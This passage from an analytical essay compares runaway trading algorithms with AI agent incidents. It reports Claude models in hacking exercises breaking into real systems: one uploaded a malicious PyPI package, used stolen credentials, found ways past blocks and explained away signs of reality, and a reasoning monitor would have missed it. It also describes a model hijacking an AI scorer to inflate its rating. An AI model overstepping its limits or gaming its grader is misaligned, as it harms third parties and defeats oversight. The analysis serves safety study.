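*From latent risk to market collapse* (Haynes, 2026) applies another idea from safety engineering, the Swiss cheese model, to the flash crash. In this model, each layer of defense has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The layers here are circuit breakers, firms' own risk controls, liquidity monitoring, regulation and human intervention. If each of the five failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all five would fail together once in 100,000 times. If the same shock made every layer fail half the time, all five would fail together about 3 percent of the time. The second calculation is closer to what happened in 2010, when one fall in prices triggered many firms' controls at once.

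Perrow's theory fits the flash crash well, but it fits Knight only partly, because a second technician with a checklist would probably have found the missed server. It fits Zillow badly, since the company had months to change course. The theory explains more because it does not fit every disaster. Perrow himself denied that the financial crisis of 2008 was a normal accident and blamed misconduct by financiers.

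The theory is also better at explaining how a fault spreads than how it starts. In a loosely coupled market, Waddell & Reed might have been the only firm to lose money from its order, but the order would still have needed a speed limit. Critch similarly treats accidents and competitive pressure as compatible explanations that suggest different fixes.

### Fixed rules, rare failures and modest losses

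Most of the programs in these cases followed fixed rules, so they are poor evidence about systems that search for ways to score well on an objective. This seriously weakens the textbook as support for Russell's remark about omitted variables or Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. It matters much less for the arguments of Hammond and colleagues and of Perrow, because a feedback loop can run away whether or not anything in it is optimizing. The pricing algorithms and vending-machine agents did optimize, but they did milder harm, mostly in simulations.

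The cases are also a biased sample, because repricing programs that work are rarely written about. The SEC's staff reviewed the research on algorithmic trading in 2020 and reported that such trading had improved liquidity and other measures of market quality in ordinary conditions, although some kinds might worsen periods of stress. *Moore's Law vs. Murphy's Law in the Financial System* (Lo, 2017) likewise lists automated trading among the useful products of financial technology before discussing flash crashes and trading errors.

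Min and Borch cite research that found about 14 small flash crashes per trading day in US markets, or some 3,500 a year, and hardly anyone hears of them. Someone who knew only the famous cases would therefore overestimate how bad a typical failure is and might underestimate how often markets misfire. We can't use the famous cases to estimate how likely a particular program is to run away, but they can show that a mechanism exists and that one failure may outweigh a great many successes. A firm that earned a dollar on each of 100 million trades and then lost as much as Knight did would have a net loss of $360 million.

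Losses in these cases were limited, and people reversed some of them quickly, because of particular features of commerce. Waddell & Reed's program had only 75,000 contracts to sell, no customer would pay $23.7 million for a book, and exchanges keep records that let them cancel trades. Sellers could not reverse sales once the goods had shipped, as happened with the phones Amazon shipped for a penny. An AI agent that can reach other people's computers might copy private data, and no one can reverse that the way an exchange cancels a trade.

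### Whether a capable agent would notice

A capable agent might notice an absurd result and stop, as a person would. Davis (2014) made a broader argument of this kind in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, disputing Bostrom's claim that ethical behavior is especially difficult to build into a machine. Current language models are evidence for Davis's view in one respect, because they can usually explain why an action would be wrong, but they may not act on that knowledge.

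Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four cybersecurity incidents gives some evidence about advanced AI agents. In each incident, Anthropic was testing a Claude model on a hacking exercise and had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected the model to the internet, and it broke into real systems. In July, Anthropic had explained that the models took these systems for part of the exercise. By September, it thought that explanation was too generous because the models had discounted strong evidence that their surroundings were real.

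In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic then showed the outputs the model had received, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. So the model could recognize one, but it interpreted the evidence differently during a task. When the researchers replayed the incident with clearer evidence, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but mostly continued, and it stopped only when they made the evidence unmistakable.

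This failure differs from bordeebook's because Mythos 5 had the relevant information and explained it away. A more capable agent may notice more, but it may also be better at finding reasons to continue.

The objective was only part of the problem. The prompts set a target but didn't say which systems were off limits, and no barrier separated the test from the internet. But a rule that protected only real systems might not have helped with a model that kept concluding that nothing was real.

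These incidents are also a selected sample, and their apparent frequency depends on which transcripts you count. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs of this kind, or one in 69 million, but most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. When the company built an exercise that could not be solved within the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The rates from the exercise are more useful for predicting what an agent will do when it can't finish its task within its limits but is able to go outside them, although the models may have recognized that they were in a simulation.

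### Differences in both directions

The programs in the older cases couldn't plan, hide what they were doing or resist being stopped. Knight's router stopped once staff disconnected it. The sell program couldn't reopen a paused exchange or look for another one. Mythos 5, however, worked around obstacles that would have stopped a fixed rule. PyPI's registration form required an email address, so the model looked for money to pay for a phone number that would let it register one. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked.

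Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents. But one of its monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's mistaken conclusion that the environment was simulated. In terms of the Swiss cheese model, the same mistake made holes in two layers of defense, the AI's own judgment and the monitor.

An agent can also interfere with its feedback signal. Hammond and colleagues trained a small language model on documents that described how to manipulate other models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as high as possible. When it expected another language model to score the reviews, it tried to hijack the scorer in 4 percent of cases, and some attempts produced a score of 1,000 on a scale from 0 to 10. It never tried this when it expected a human reader. The model was trained on descriptions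 of the method, so the experiment doesn't show that models invent it unprompted, but a repricing program could not have used it at all.

Other differences favor agents. An owner can tell an agent in ordinary words what matters, and the agent can apply the instruction to situations the owner never thought of. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, but it attacked much less often in replays with signs that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, which no pricing formula could have done. But in most replays the internal model carried on, so its owners couldn't have relied on it to stop.

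An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise but had no way to do so, and it then broke into other systems. This resembles the older cases more than anything else in Anthropic's report does, because there was no way to stop.

It isn't clear that speed makes agents more dangerous than trading programs. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, long enough for someone to intervene, but nobody was watching closely. Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August. A slow agent without effective supervision can do as much damage as a fast one, and a circuit breaker that reacts only to speed wouldn't catch the slow agent.

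Agents are also harder to test. Anyone who had seen both textbook sellers' pricing rules could have calculated in advance how the prices would climb, but no such calculation exists for an agent that may behave differently each time it starts from the same point. Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't included an exercise with conflicting signs about whether the situation was real and no permitted solution, and the company expects that other gaps remain.
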